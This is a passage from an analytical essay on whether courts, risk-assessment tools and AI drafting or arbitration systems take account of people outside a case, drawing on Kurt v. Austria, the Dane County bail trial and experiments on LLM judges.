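The first two words mean that officials must ask questions and collect information themselves, because a victim may play down the danger or be unable to describe it. The victim's own view is a starting point, but officials cannot rely on it alone. To make the assessment comprehensive, they can use standard checklists based on sound research, but the judgement of well-trained officers remains essential. If violence affects several people, directly or indirectly, the assessment must be able to identify all potential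 victims, and officials should remember that each may face a different level of risk. They should also share information with people who regularly see those at risk, including teachers.

The court nevertheless found, by ten votes to seven, that Austria had not violated the right to life. The majority accepted that nobody had explicitly assessed the risk to the children separately, but held that doing so would not have changed the outcome. On the information available at the time, the mother was the main target, the children had suffered non-lethal violence, and nothing pointed to danger at their school. The majority also considered that the father had aimed all his threats at the mother, including those to kill the children.

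The seven dissenting judges agreed with the principles but thought the police had failed to apply them. They pointed out that the father had explicitly threatened to kill the children, and that a violent man who faces separation may attack his children to punish their mother. They also thought the police had paid too little attention to his gambling, his suicidal threats and the choking, and too much to how calm he seemed at the station.

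The dissent is more convincing about the threats. A man who says he will kill a child may be trying to frighten the mother, but the child is the one who would die. Treating this as a threat to her alone repeats the mistake of a form with room for only one victim. The majority is more convincing when it warns against hindsight. The father had obeyed the earlier order, he had no registered gun, and neither the mother nor her counsellor had asked for a ban on all contact with the children.

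Austria changed its law after the killing. From September 2013, police could bar a violent person from the school of an endangered child under 14, and they had to tell the school when they did so.

### What does this standard demand of a score for one person?

The duty in *Kurt* falls on the authorities as a whole, so they may use a score for one person as part of a wider assessment. The expert group that monitors Europe's main treaty on violence against women told the court that VioGén was one of several internationally recognised tools. But the group said that any assessment must systematically cover the woman's children. Police who have a score for the mother still need to find out who else is in danger, and a judge should not treat a low score for her as evidence that her children are safe.

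VioGén's categories for children identify those who may be at risk, but someone then has to assess how serious the danger is and where it might arise. The system's notice to judges and prosecutors only recommends an expert assessment, so whether it protects the child depends on what they do next.

A designer could instead give the whole household one score, equal to the highest risk that any member faces. If the mother's risk is 2% and her son's is 6%, the household would score 6%. This would alert the police to the danger, but they couldn't tell from the score whether to watch the home or warn the school. A separate risk level for each member would help them decide, and would fit the court's remark that risks can differ within a family.

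However, it may not be possible to build a reliable statistical score for a child. The 68 killings since 2013 are too few to support a detailed model, even if the ministry linked them to its records. Non-lethal attacks on children are more common, but a model trained on them would predict a different harm. It is probably more realistic to use a checklist of questions about each child and have a trained person interpret the answers.

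Separate assessments would also need resources. VioGén's designers set its cut-offs partly to match what the police could provide. If counting children's risks moved more families to the higher levels and no officers were added, the ministry would have to raise the cut-offs or give each family less protection, and some women who now receive patrols could lose them.

In a separate opinion, eight of the judges in the *Kurt* majority warned that a standard form may lack a question about the one fact that matters in a case, and that officers may come to treat it as routine paperwork. A completed form therefore doesn't prove that anyone made a real assessment, and an assessment can be adequate without a standard form.

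A family that sues because nobody assessed the child separately may lose even if it proves this. In *Kurt*, the court found no violation by Austria because a proper assessment would not have revealed a real and immediate risk to the child's life. The family would have to point to facts that the authorities knew, or could have discovered by asking, such as an explicit threat to the child.

A separate assessment could also find that a child is in little danger. The same eight judges accepted that violence between partners may increase the risk to children in the family, but said this general link cannot justify cutting off a child's contact with a parent unless there are concrete signs of danger. If a court stopped visits solely because the mother had a high score, it would again be treating her risk as the child's.

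## Do AI systems that draft or decide civil cases consider anyone but the two sides?

Under *Kurt*, officials dealing with domestic violence must look for everyone in danger, even people nobody has mentioned. A judge in an ordinary civil dispute has no such general duty and works mostly from what the two sides file. Some judges and arbitrators now use software to draft decisions from those filings.

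Suppose a landlord sues a restaurant that rents the ground floor. The restaurant has stopped paying rent because the roof leaks, and the landlord wants the unpaid rent and the premises back. The restaurant's boiler also heats the flat upstairs, where an 80-year-old woman lives. If the restaurant closes in January, she will have no heating. This matters if the judge can choose when the restaurant has to leave, though it has no bearing on who broke the lease. The restaurant's lawyer might mention her as a reason for delay, or might never think of it.

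### Learned Hand in Los Angeles

In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, began a pilot of Learned Hand, an AI tool for judges made by a company of the same name. The tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026). Six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly for research, summarising motions and help with tentative (provisional) rulings.

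Judges upload the case materials, and the tool organises the record, researches the law and drafts text with links back to the file, according to Learned Hand's announcement. Legaltech Hub's directory entry *Learned Hand AI* adds that the tool extracts relevant facts, identifies the disputed issues and sorts the arguments in the filings. The court requires judges to review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*.

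It is unclear whether the tool has affected any live case in Los Angeles. In May 2026, a court spokesperson told CalMatters that the court was testing it on motions judges had already decided and was months or years away from adopting such a tool. The contract, however, allows tests on live cases. The Michigan Supreme Court has used the software since the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal.

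The tool might take the woman upstairs into account if the restaurant's lawyer had attached a letter about the boiler to the case file. But a tool that organizes a case around the disputed issues could easily treat the letter as irrelevant, because the two sides are arguing about a roof.

The company's checks might not reveal the omission. Its "Deep Verify" process compares every sentence of a draft order with the sources, which is a sensible protection against invented precedents, but if the draft leaves the woman out, there is no sentence about her to check. The court's spokesperson told CalMatters that it judges the tool by the standards it applies to law clerks, including accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. A draft about the lease could meet these standards without mentioning the heating.

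Some motions require the judge to consider absent people. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group, most of whom take no part. The others count as represented, but they may never have heard of the case. When the named plaintiffs and the defendant settle, both ask the judge to approve the deal, so there may be nobody left to argue against it. California judges therefore must examine whether the settlement is fair. The Los Angeles contract covers these motions, and according to Legaltech Hub, the analysis follows the legal standard for each type of motion. A tool that applied the fairness standard properly would have to consider the absent members, but almost all its information about the deal might come from people who wanted it approved.

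A judge who thought of the boiler could also ask a follow-up question about it. The founder, Shlomo Klapper, has described a click-and-choose system in which judges don't need to write prompts, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua's *Суд у США тестує ШІ для підготовки судових рішень у цивільних справах*. That makes the tool easier to use, but it leaves the first set of questions to the company and the court. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot told the Los Angeles Times that an AI draft can become the reference point for any later thinking, even if a judge doesn't adopt it.

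### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the two sides agree to let a private arbitrator, rather than a court, settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases, launched an AI system for construction disputes in November 2025. The system handles only two-party cases without live witnesses, and both parties must agree to use it.

The American Arbitration Association describes the procedure in its *AI Arbitrator*. Each side submits its claims, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. The software then writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues, and the parties can comment on it. The parties then see nothing more until the final award. The software analyses the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can give it feedback. It also drafts an award, which the arbitrator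 reviews, revises if necessary and issues.

The parties are the "first level" of human oversight, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). They are well placed to notice when the software has misunderstood their own claims, but they have little reason to correct a mistake that suits them both. Suppose a developer and a builder disagree over who should pay for a faulty roof, and both blame the roofer, who is not a party. The software summarises their submissions accurately, and both approve a case history in which the roofer did bad work. The roofer may have photographs showing a design fault, but neither side has asked for them. The award normally wouldn't bind the roofer, but the builder might rely on it to refuse to pay the roofer's last invoice.

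The human arbitrator could notice that the file contains only one account of the roofer's work. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the arbitrator is responsible for finding and correcting any deficiencies. But the arbitrator works from the same documents as the AI, and there is no hearing where a witness could mention that the roofer warned everyone about the design.

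The training data probably also make the model less likely to consider outsiders. The American Arbitration Association trained it on more than 1,500 of its construction awards, according to HSF Kramer's *The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator* (2025). Arbitrators write awards to settle claims between the parties, so the training data would include few discussions of anyone else. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* describes the model's draft as "responsive to the parties' submissions". The parties have agreed to pay for this, and an arbitrator who went much further could exceed the powers they granted.

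The harm to outsiders is probably limited for now, because these disputes are between businesses that chose the system. The association plans to extend it to other types of case. The same design would be riskier in a case such as a dispute between a care home and its owner, where the residents might be the people most affected.

### A question with two possible answers

AI systems that draft civil rulings and those that decide cases both start from what the two sides have submitted. If a system also has to decide only which side should win, its result can leave out the effects on people outside the case, even when those people appear in the facts.

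Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied how much a model's ruling depends on the quality of the advocates. They took 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which appeal judges had disagreed, so that neither answer was obviously right. Four language models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty models, or versions of models with different settings, then acted as judges. The researchers gave each judge the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, and told it to reason step by step and end with a line containing only the name of the party that should win.

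If the landlord's case went through this procedure, the only possible results would be "landlord" and "restaurant". The model could discuss the woman upstairs in its reasoning, but it could not give the result "the landlord wins, but the restaurant must keep the boiler running until March". An outsider's interest often affects the terms of an order more than who wins, so asking only who wins leaves out the part of the decision that matters most to her. Suttle and Lillis discarded 35 of about 24,000 trials because the answer did not clearly name a party. They would also have discarded an answer that said the court should hear from the woman before naming a winner.

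That rule was reasonable for an experiment meant to count how often each advocate won. Working tools are less restrictive, since a draft order can include dates and conditions. The experiment shows what a question with only two possible answers leaves out, but it doesn't show that Learned Hand or the AI arbitrator is limited to one.

Its main results also matter to people without an advocate. For any two advocates, Suttle and Lillis defined a judge's persuadability as

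|wins for the first − wins for the second| / (2 × number of trials)

Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so if the quality of the arguments didn't affect a judge's decisions, each should win about half the time, for a value of 0. If one advocate won 75 of 100 trials, the value would be (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Across all pairs, the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to just over 90% of the time.

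No one in the case represents the woman who lives above the restaurant. If the restaurant's lawyer mentions her, it is to use her heating as an argument for the restaurant, and the argument's effect on a model may depend on how well the lawyer writes. If the restaurant's owner decides to close anyway, the lawyer no longer has a reason to mention her.

Suttle and Lillis also tested how models respond to arguments that nobody answers. They asked each model to decide a case from the facts alone, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. The model saw only the new argument in one version of the test and also saw its earlier answer in the other. The table shows how often some of the larger models changed sides, with ranges covering two settings or versions of each model.

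| Model | Changed sides after seeing only the new argument | Changed sides when its earlier answer was also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11–18% | 55–66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7–11% | 10–11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17–19% | 6–11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74–76% | 46–59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81–93% | 65–69% |

A judge reviewing a class-action settlement may also hear only one side of the argument, because both parties argue for approval and the absent members may not reply. A model that usually gives in to unanswered arguments would protect those members poorly. The large models from the three companies that supply Learned Hand mostly didn't give in, except for Claude when it was shown its earlier answer. But the test used contested appeals rather than settlements, and CalMatters doesn't identify which versions Learned Hand uses.

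### What do experiments show about how models judge?

In *Judge AI* (2025), the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The materials varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy and largely ignored precedent, while GPT-4o did the opposite. Changing the prompt did little to make it decide more like the judges. In their 2026 follow-up about which state's law governed a car accident, GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while federal judges did so about half the time.

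If this tendency extends to outsiders, such a model may be more reliable than a human judge when the law requires a court to weigh their interests, and less responsive when the law only permits it. It might apply the fairness test for a class settlement more consistently than a tired judge would. But it might do less for the woman upstairs if her best hope is that a judge will feel sorry for her and postpone the closure. This is an inference, because the experiments varied sympathy for a party, not for somebody outside the case.

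A model can follow the law closely without reading it literally. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested whether models take a rule's purpose into account. In one of their stories, a restaurant bans dogs to stop pets disturbing the customers. A customer with a well-behaved guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but doesn't defeat its purpose. A customer with a squawking parrot defeats the purpose without breaking the wording. The researchers asked 115 people and four language models whether each customer had broken the rule. They used published stories and also wrote new ones after the models' training data ended, so that the models could not have memorised the answers to those.

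Both the wording and the purpose affected the models' judgements, as they did people's. In the new stories, purpose mattered nearly as much as wording. The result held in later experiments with newer models, and giving the models more time to reason usually made no detectable difference.

This finding is the most encouraging for people outside a case, because many rules exist to protect them. The other diners are not parties to the dispute between the restaurant and the parrot's owner, but a model that considers the rule's purpose will take their peace and quiet into account. However, the researchers told the models the purpose, which in a real case the model would have to find in the statute or the filings. Considering a rule's purpose also helps only the people the rule is meant to protect. A lease clause about roof repairs exists for the landlord and the restaurant, so considering its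 purpose would not help the woman upstairs.

Suttle and Lillis provide some evidence in the other direction. They sorted arguments by whether they relied on a law's text, its purpose, precedent or the wider legal system. Across all the judges, a submission that relied mainly on purpose had about 35% lower odds of winning than one that relied mainly on text, after controlling for the types of argument that came first and last. But advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them, so weaker cases could explain the lower odds. Nunes and colleagues had more control over this because they varied the wording and the purpose separately.

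Legal terms can also leave open who counts as affected. California's Probate Code, which covers matters such as dead people's estates, lets the meaning of "interested person" vary with the purpose of the proceeding. In Riverside County, seven civil and probate attorneys have access to Learned Hand, mainly to draft research memos. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) warns that a model may choose one meaning of an open term without showing the alternatives. If a memo treated only heirs and creditors as interested, a carer who had lived with the dead person for ten years might be left out before the judge had considered whether the term covered them. The paper bases its warning on theory and examples, and does not measure how often this happens in courts.

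Human judges also choose one meaning, but they may not all choose the same one. In the first experiment by Nunes and colleagues, answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus varied only about half as much as people's, even though the researchers adjusted the models' settings to increase variation. If a whole court relied on one model, a borderline group of outsiders might be left out every time instead of only by some judges. The same consistency would help the group if the model's reading included them.

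None of these experiments tested whether a model notices or weighs the interests of a non-party. An input-change test could do this by running two otherwise identical files, one of which mentions an upstairs neighbour, and checking whether the ruling changes. It would need repeated runs, because Suttle and Lillis found that merely swapping the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model.

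### Do human judges have the same problem?

Two-sided litigation also limits human judges, partly for good reasons. Suttle and Lillis quote the legal scholar Peter Cane, who says the right to a fair hearing includes a decision based only on material that the parties have seen and could answer. A judge who privately investigated the building's heating would deny the landlord the chance to answer what the judge found. By this standard, it is proper for a tool to use only the filings.

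But a judge can ask the parties a question and still respect their right to answer. At a hearing, the judge could ask who else uses the boiler, and both lawyers could respond. If software produces a draft before the hearing, the judge could be less likely to ask that question when the draft looks complete, and more likely when it includes a list of facts to check.

Software may even identify outsiders whom a busy judge would miss. Klapper told the Los Angeles Times that some of his cases had once waited almost a year because he could not find five hours to read the long motions. A model can process thousands of pages in minutes and might find the one letter about the heating. To be fair, software should be compared with a judge who has limited time to read.

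A developer could also tell the model to list everyone whom either result would affect, with the page where each person appears. This would be an easy improvement for people already in the file. If neither side has mentioned the woman upstairs, the model can't list her, but it could still suggest that the judge ask whether anyone else depends on the building's services. The suggestion would be a guess based on general knowledge, so the judge would have to treat it as a question, not as evidence.

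Without limits, such a list could include the restaurant's cooks, suppliers and regular customers. The developer would need to have the list sorted by whether the law requires, permits or forbids the court to consider each interest. Otherwise a judge might ignore the whole list or rely on something the law excludes. Judges don't have to write prompts for Learned Hand, so the company or the court would probably have to build in this instruction.

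In the AI arbitrator's procedure, the list could go into the case summary that the parties review. If it appeared only in the later analysis, which they never see, the arbitrator might act on a claim about the roofer that neither side could have answered. Even if the list were in the summary, the roofer would not know about the case unless somebody told them.

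## How can an omission be found when neither party complains?

If a judge evicts a restaurant in January and a woman living upstairs loses her heating as a result, neither the landlord nor the restaurant is likely to appeal on her behalf, so the court may never learn what happened to her. To find out whether its software overlooks people like her, a court has to check for this itself or let someone else check.

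### What an appeal court can see

Research on automating courts mostly examines whether software can reproduce a judge's rulings and reasoning. Blass argues in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* that this treats the court as the only observer. He borrows the computer science concept of behavioural equivalence, under which two systems count as the same if a given observer cannot tell their outputs apart. In one of his examples, two programs add 47 and 85. One adds the digits column by column. The other moves 1 from the second number to the first, eighty-five times. Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell the programs apart, but a programmer investigating why the computer has slowed down can.

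Blass suggests that if the judicial system is the observer, a difference counts only if a party could have appealed over it under the old system. He accepts this as a minimum standard, but it misses a lot. Appeal courts do not reverse a decision over a "harmless error", a mistake that didn't affect the result, so they would see no difference between software that makes one such mistake per case and software that makes a dozen. They could also miss a shift across thousands of cases if each decision was acceptable on its own.

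Another problem for people outside the case is that only a party can normally appeal. Imagine that judges in one city can give a losing tenant between 14 and 60 days to leave, and often allow longer if a neighbour would otherwise suffer, for example by losing heating in winter. The court then adopts software that always sets 14 days. Because judges could already set 14 days, a tenant would struggle to win an appeal over it. The appeal court would not see the change, even though more neighbours would lose their heating.

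Some of those neighbours would notice the omission, but their knowledge makes no difference to the court unless some procedure brings it before the judge. Blass describes a judge alone in her chambers who might be reading a clerk's draft or playing solitaire. Her pet cockatiel knows which, but it can't tell anyone, so the two activities are equivalent as far as the court is concerned.

### Who else would notice?

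Blass's other observers include the parties, judges, the public, the media, interest groups and the government, and he says the list is incomplete. Somebody will notice any change, so no replacement can be equivalent for everyone. He does not oppose all change, since a court can switch the brand of coffee in the jurors' waiting room even if someone notices. He wants policymakers to know what they are trading, and he describes four kinds of trade-off.

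A change can affect access to information, meaning what comes out of the system and who receives it. If a judge decides bail in open court, a grandmother in the public seats hears that her grandchildren's mother is going to jail, so she can collect the children. If software issues the decision online, she may hear nothing. A change can also affect the process, including who can take part. Blass gives the example of software that reads filings faster than a clerk but struggles with handwriting, which would hurt people without lawyers.

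Trade-offs in reasoning concern how the system reaches its conclusion. Blass imagines grainy footage of 25 prisoners, 24 of whom are killing a guard while one tries to stop them. A prisoner picked at random is 96% likely to be guilty, but convicting him on that basis would not be justice. Finally, outcomes can change, including the number of parents in jail.

Blass's procedure is to list the immediate changes, look for further effects, and ask what each interested group would see. Those effects often appear somewhere other than the part of the system that policymakers meant to change. The US Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, for example, aimed to reduce judges' discretion, but it unexpectedly led most defendants to accept plea deals instead of going to trial. For a tool that recommends bail decisions, the list might begin like this:

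| Observer | What they can see | What to compare before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal court | Errors that a party raises | Successful appeals |
| Defence lawyer | Whether anyone asks about the household | Share of hearings in which someone mentions a dependant |
| School | Absences and sudden departures | School changes among defendants' children |
| Landlord | Unpaid rent | Arrears and evictions at defendants' addresses |
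| Child protection service | Children left without a carer | Emergency placements after an arrest |
| Relative who takes the children in | Costs and lost working hours | Answers in interviews |

The court has to start collecting these figures before it introduces the tool, or it will have no baseline. Even then, something else that changes at the same time may affect the figures. Dane County, Wisconsin, changed the timing of defendants' first hearings in the early stages of its work on a bail tool, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. Someone who simply compared figures from before and after the tool's introduction could have mistaken the effect of that change for an effect of the tool.

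### Checks before anyone uses the tool

The check that takes the least work is to list the people the tool could affect. For each order it can recommend, someone asks who lives with the defendant, depends on them, owns property with them or is afraid of them. This should identify children and co-owners, but it will miss anyone whose connection to the case is unusual, like a neighbour who depends on a restaurant's boiler.

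Blass therefore suggests that people should be able to add themselves to the list. To do that, they have to know the tool exists. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues point out in *Taking Algorithms to Courts* that people may not realise an algorithm helped make a decision about them. The sister who shares the mother's flat is even less likely to know, because the decision isn't about her. Metcalf and colleagues think written impact assessments, which some laws now require, could help, but only if the public can see and contest them.

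Somebody can also find an omission by reading the tool's inputs and objective. Dane County's tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), estimates the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. It uses the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, so a reader can quickly see that it has no information about children. *Access to Algorithms* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020) explains that anyone in the United States can request government documents under public-records laws, even if the decision doesn't affect them. A journalist or charity can therefore ask on a family's behalf. But governments often refuse because the information is a private vendor's trade secret.

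If the tool is a language model, the reader also needs its instructions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, asked Llama 3 to act as a Dane County judge and choose between release and cash bail. They told the model to weigh the risk of "unnecessary incarceration" against the three risks that the PSA estimates. The prompt did not mention anyone who depended on the defendant, and the facts it supplied were the PSA's inputs. Today's models are far stronger than Llama 3, but with the same prompt they would have no information about the children either.

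Reading a model's inputs to find omissions works less well when the model receives the whole case file. The file may mention a child, but that does not show whether the child affects the result.

### Changing one fact in the file

An input-change test can show whether one fact affects the result. Metcalf and colleagues describe German journalists who ran such a test on software that rated job applicants from video interviews. Adding a bookcase to the background changed an applicant's scores considerably.

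Suppose a court wants to test a language model that reads bail files and recommends release or detention. The testers make two copies of 200 old files. One copy states that the defendant lives alone, and the other that the defendant is the sole carer of a four-year-old. Since a language model can give different answers to the same question, the testers also run the first copy twice. These are invented results:

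| Comparison | Detention becomes release | Release becomes detention | Files that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same copy, run twice | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Without the child, then with the child | 22 | 4 | 26 |

The recommendation changed in 26 files when the testers added the child, but it also changed in 8 when they altered nothing, so the child probably accounts for about 18 of the changes. Random variation moved 4 defendants towards detention and 4 towards release, while adding the child moved defendants mostly towards release. If adding the child had also moved only 4 in each direction, the testers would have found no sign that the model responds to children.

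Whether that would be a fault depends on the law. Maine requires judges to consider caregiving, so a model whose recommendation never changes with it omits something the law requires. A judge can correct this by considering the child separately, but nobody can if software issues the order automatically. In an American federal court, the same omission is ordinarily not a legal error. Sometimes the fault is that the recommendation does change, for example if adding a frightened neighbour to a New York file makes the model recommend detention for the neighbour's safety.

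Even in Maine, the recommendation doesn't have to change in every file. In the earlier bail example, counting the children's loss mattered only for defendants with a risk between 0.25 and 0.35. If none of the 200 files fell in that range, finding no changes would prove nothing, so the testers should include plenty of borderline cases.

The test covers only the facts that someone thinks of altering, and it cannot show what a judge will do with the recommendation. An altered file may also contradict itself. If it describes a man raising a four-year-old in a single-sex hostel, the model may be responding to the contradiction rather than to the child.

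### The Dane County experiment

Researchers can learn how a tool affects real decisions by giving it to a court in some cases and withholding it in others. Dane County did this with the PSA. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, calls this the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. The commissioner, the judicial officer at the first hearing, received a printout with the defendant's PSA scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even. The commissioner then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home on a signed promise to return.

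Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the score changed some decisions but had no detectable effect on what happened afterwards. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% without it. Most of that difference came from defendants who had to pay bail of $500 or less instead. About 28% of all defendants in the printout group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were also no significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

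Danser and colleagues suspect that the PSA predicted risk poorly in Dane County and that bail rarely changes how people behave. They estimate that a stricter type of bond would keep only about 5% of defendants from doing something like missing a court date.

Danser and colleagues say the tool "caused no harms", which goes further than their evidence. The Dane County Community Justice Council more accurately says that the study did not identify any harmful effects. The reported outcomes included nothing about defendants' families. The finding on days in jail is somewhat reassuring, because if the total stayed the same, families as a group probably lost about as much time with their relatives as before. But the total would also stay the same if parents spent more days in jail and people without children spent fewer.

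Bail can hurt a family even when it adds no jail time. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies, so someone has to deposit the full amount with the court. If the sister pays with $500 she had saved for rent, the mother goes home and the trial's results show no harm. The printout made small bail payments more common among defendants with a score of 5, so it would be worth finding out who paid.

### A utility function without a family

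The formula that Imai and colleagues used to work out the best decision for each defendant also leaves out families. It gives each decision a utility, a number for how good the result is:

- −c₀ if the decision is too lenient to prevent misconduct, such as a missed court date
- 1 if it is just strict enough
- 1 − c₁ if it is stricter than necessary

Here c₀ is the cost of the misconduct and c₁ is the cost of an unnecessarily harsh decision. Imai and colleagues let policymakers choose both values, and use c₀ = 2 and c₁ = 1 as an example. Suppose a defendant has a 0.3 chance of missing court unless there is cash bail, and a 0.7 chance of attending either way. The expected utilities are:

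signature bond: 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1

cash bail: 0.7 × (1 − 1) + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

Cash bail is a better example. A policymaker who worries about families could raise c₁, but c₁ applies equally to defendants with and without children. It also counts only harsh decisions that turn out to be unnecessary, so it leaves out a child who loses her carer because her mother cannot pay bail, if jailing the mother does prevent a missed court date.

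The formula would be more accurate if it subtracted the family's expected loss, k, whenever a defendant with dependants gets cash bail. If k is 0.3, the utility of cash bail falls from 0.3 to 0, and the signature bond becomes the better choice. For a defendant without dependants, cash bail is still better. If release would endanger someone at home, the formula would also have to subtract that danger from the utility of the signature bond.

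Imai and colleagues applied their formula to preliminary data on 1,891 cases and found that a signature bond was best for the vast majority of defendants, unless misconduct was considered much worse than unnecessary harshness. Counting the harm that bail does to families would strengthen that conclusion in cases where release endangers nobody at home.

The county ended the random comparison without waiting for the final results. From January 2020, it provided the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody, according to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. Four years later, the researchers reported that the tool had not improved outcomes. If the PSA has harmed families since the comparison ended, that harm will be harder to show.

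### Following families afterwards

Researchers could still link the trial's court records to school, health or housing records, much as the judge-assignment studies in Sweden did. Case numbers determined who got the printout, so defendants' children should have been similar at the start in cases with and without it. If more children in one group later changed schools, the printout would be a likely cause.

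The difficulty is that this would take a lot of families. Suppose, using invented figures, that courts using a tool jail an extra 5 of every 100 parents, and that jailing a parent raises their children's chance of changing schools by 20 percentage points. Across all the children, the increase is only 1 point. If 20% of the children would have changed schools anyway, researchers would need about 25,000 children in each group to have a good chance of detecting it, which is more than one county can provide. The team behind the Dane County trial is running similar trials elsewhere, so researchers might be able to combine them.

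Linked records also miss people whose relationship to the defendant is not on file, such as an unmarried partner or a friend who shares the rent. The records include events such as an eviction, but not feelings such as a child's fear. Linking them gives researchers private information about people who have not been accused of anything, so a court would need legal authority and strict limits on how the information is used.

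An outside audit can find information missing from records, such as why some abused women delay going to the police. Eticas first offered Spain's Interior Ministry a free, confidential internal audit of VioGén, but the offer did not lead to one. It then worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence, and relied on interviews and published sources. Eticas acknowledges that external methods are not conclusive, though they can justify raising questions that can be answered only with the ministry's data. An auditor with full access could test how changing the inputs affects the scores and compare old scores with later events, but would still need to interview families.

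When someone dies or suffers serious harm, investigators can go through everything officials knew and when they knew it. This can uncover a specific omission, for example that nobody warned the school in *Kurt v. Austria*. This kind of review suits rare and terrible events that would hardly affect an average.

Death reviews are a poor way to find common harms. If a tool overlooked 1,000 children, of whom one died and 300 had to change schools, a death review would cover only the one who died. Reviewers also know that the child died, so a warning sign may look clearer to them than it did at the time. A threat mentioned in 90% of the files on children who died is much less important if 85% of the other files mention one too. Reviewers therefore need to read some similar files in which nobody died.

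### Would a judge have noticed?

All these methods could make a tool look bad simply because nobody applied them to judges. Imai and colleagues report that defence lawyers in Dane County sometimes told the judge whether a defendant had a job or family in the area, which they usually knew from a paralegal's earlier interview. In other cases, the judge may have had no more information about a defendant's children than the PSA used.

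A court can test judges in roughly the same way as software, but it takes more work. A judge who sees the same file twice will remember it, so the testers have to give the two versions to different judges. If judges release 60% of defendants without a child and 66% of those with one, the testers would need about 1,000 decisions on each version to detect the difference reliably. If the judges ignore children too, the tool has not made things worse, though both the judges' decisions and the tool's may be unlawful where the law requires the child to be considered.

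A tool that uses no information about children can still be better or worse for them than a judge, depending on how strict it is. Dane County's judge set cash bail for about 25% of defendants when no printout was provided, while the PSA would have recommended it for about 36%, according to figures from Ben-Michael and colleagues. Following the tool in every case would probably have put more families at risk of losing a parent or their savings. New York City's tool, by contrast, recommended release without bail 88% of the time between 2021 and 2023, but judges did not follow it, according to *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025). Following a tool like that may separate fewer families than relying on a judge who asks about the children but still sets bail.

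Few courts let a bail tool decide alone, so the most useful comparison is usually between a judge with the tool and the same judge without it. The result may not apply to other judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges with different biases, and the measured effect of the score varied with those biases. A court that adopts the PSA should therefore run its own trial of it.

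Such a trial could also measure the share of hearings in which anyone mentions a dependant. If that share fell from 40% without the printout to 25% with it, the tool would be making people less likely to raise the subject, even if days in jail stayed the same. If the share rose, perhaps because the printout saved time, the tool would be helping judges notice children it has no information about. The court would have the results within months and wouldn't need access to anybody's school records.

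## How can someone outside the case be heard, or undo the result?

A trial like Dane County's can show a court how its software affects families in general, but it doesn't help the woman above the restaurant, who will lose her heating in January. She needs a way to speak to the judge before the decision or challenge it afterwards. Courts had procedures for this long before they had software, but most work only if the outsider hears about the case in time and can find out why the court decided as it did.

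### Joining the case before judgment

People can't join a case they don't know about. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), a New York bank had pooled 113 small trusts and asked a court to approve its accounts, notifying the beneficiaries only through a newspaper. The US Supreme Court accepted this for people the bank couldn't trace, but held that the bank had to write to those whose addresses it knew. This duty protects people whose legal rights the case will settle. The woman upstairs may not qualify, since an eviction judgment decides only the rights of the landlord and the restaurant.

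A computer that already has someone's address can send them notice at almost no cost. But if the software also issues the order within seconds, the notice arrives after the decision.

Compulsory joinder can bring an outsider into a case even if they did not ask to take part. Under Rule 19 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a US federal court must add an absent person as a party, if it can, when it cannot fully settle the dispute without them. It must also add them if they claim an interest in the subject of the case and a decision in their absence could make that interest harder to protect or leave an existing party with conflicting obligations. If the court cannot add the person, it decides whether to continue without them or dismiss the case.

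A co-owner is a typical example of someone who should be included in a lawsuit over who owns a house. The woman upstairs from the restaurant has a weaker claim to be included, even if her own lease promises heating. The court can decide who broke the restaurant's lease without her, and she could still sue the landlord over the heating. Most evictions go to state courts, many of which have similar rules.

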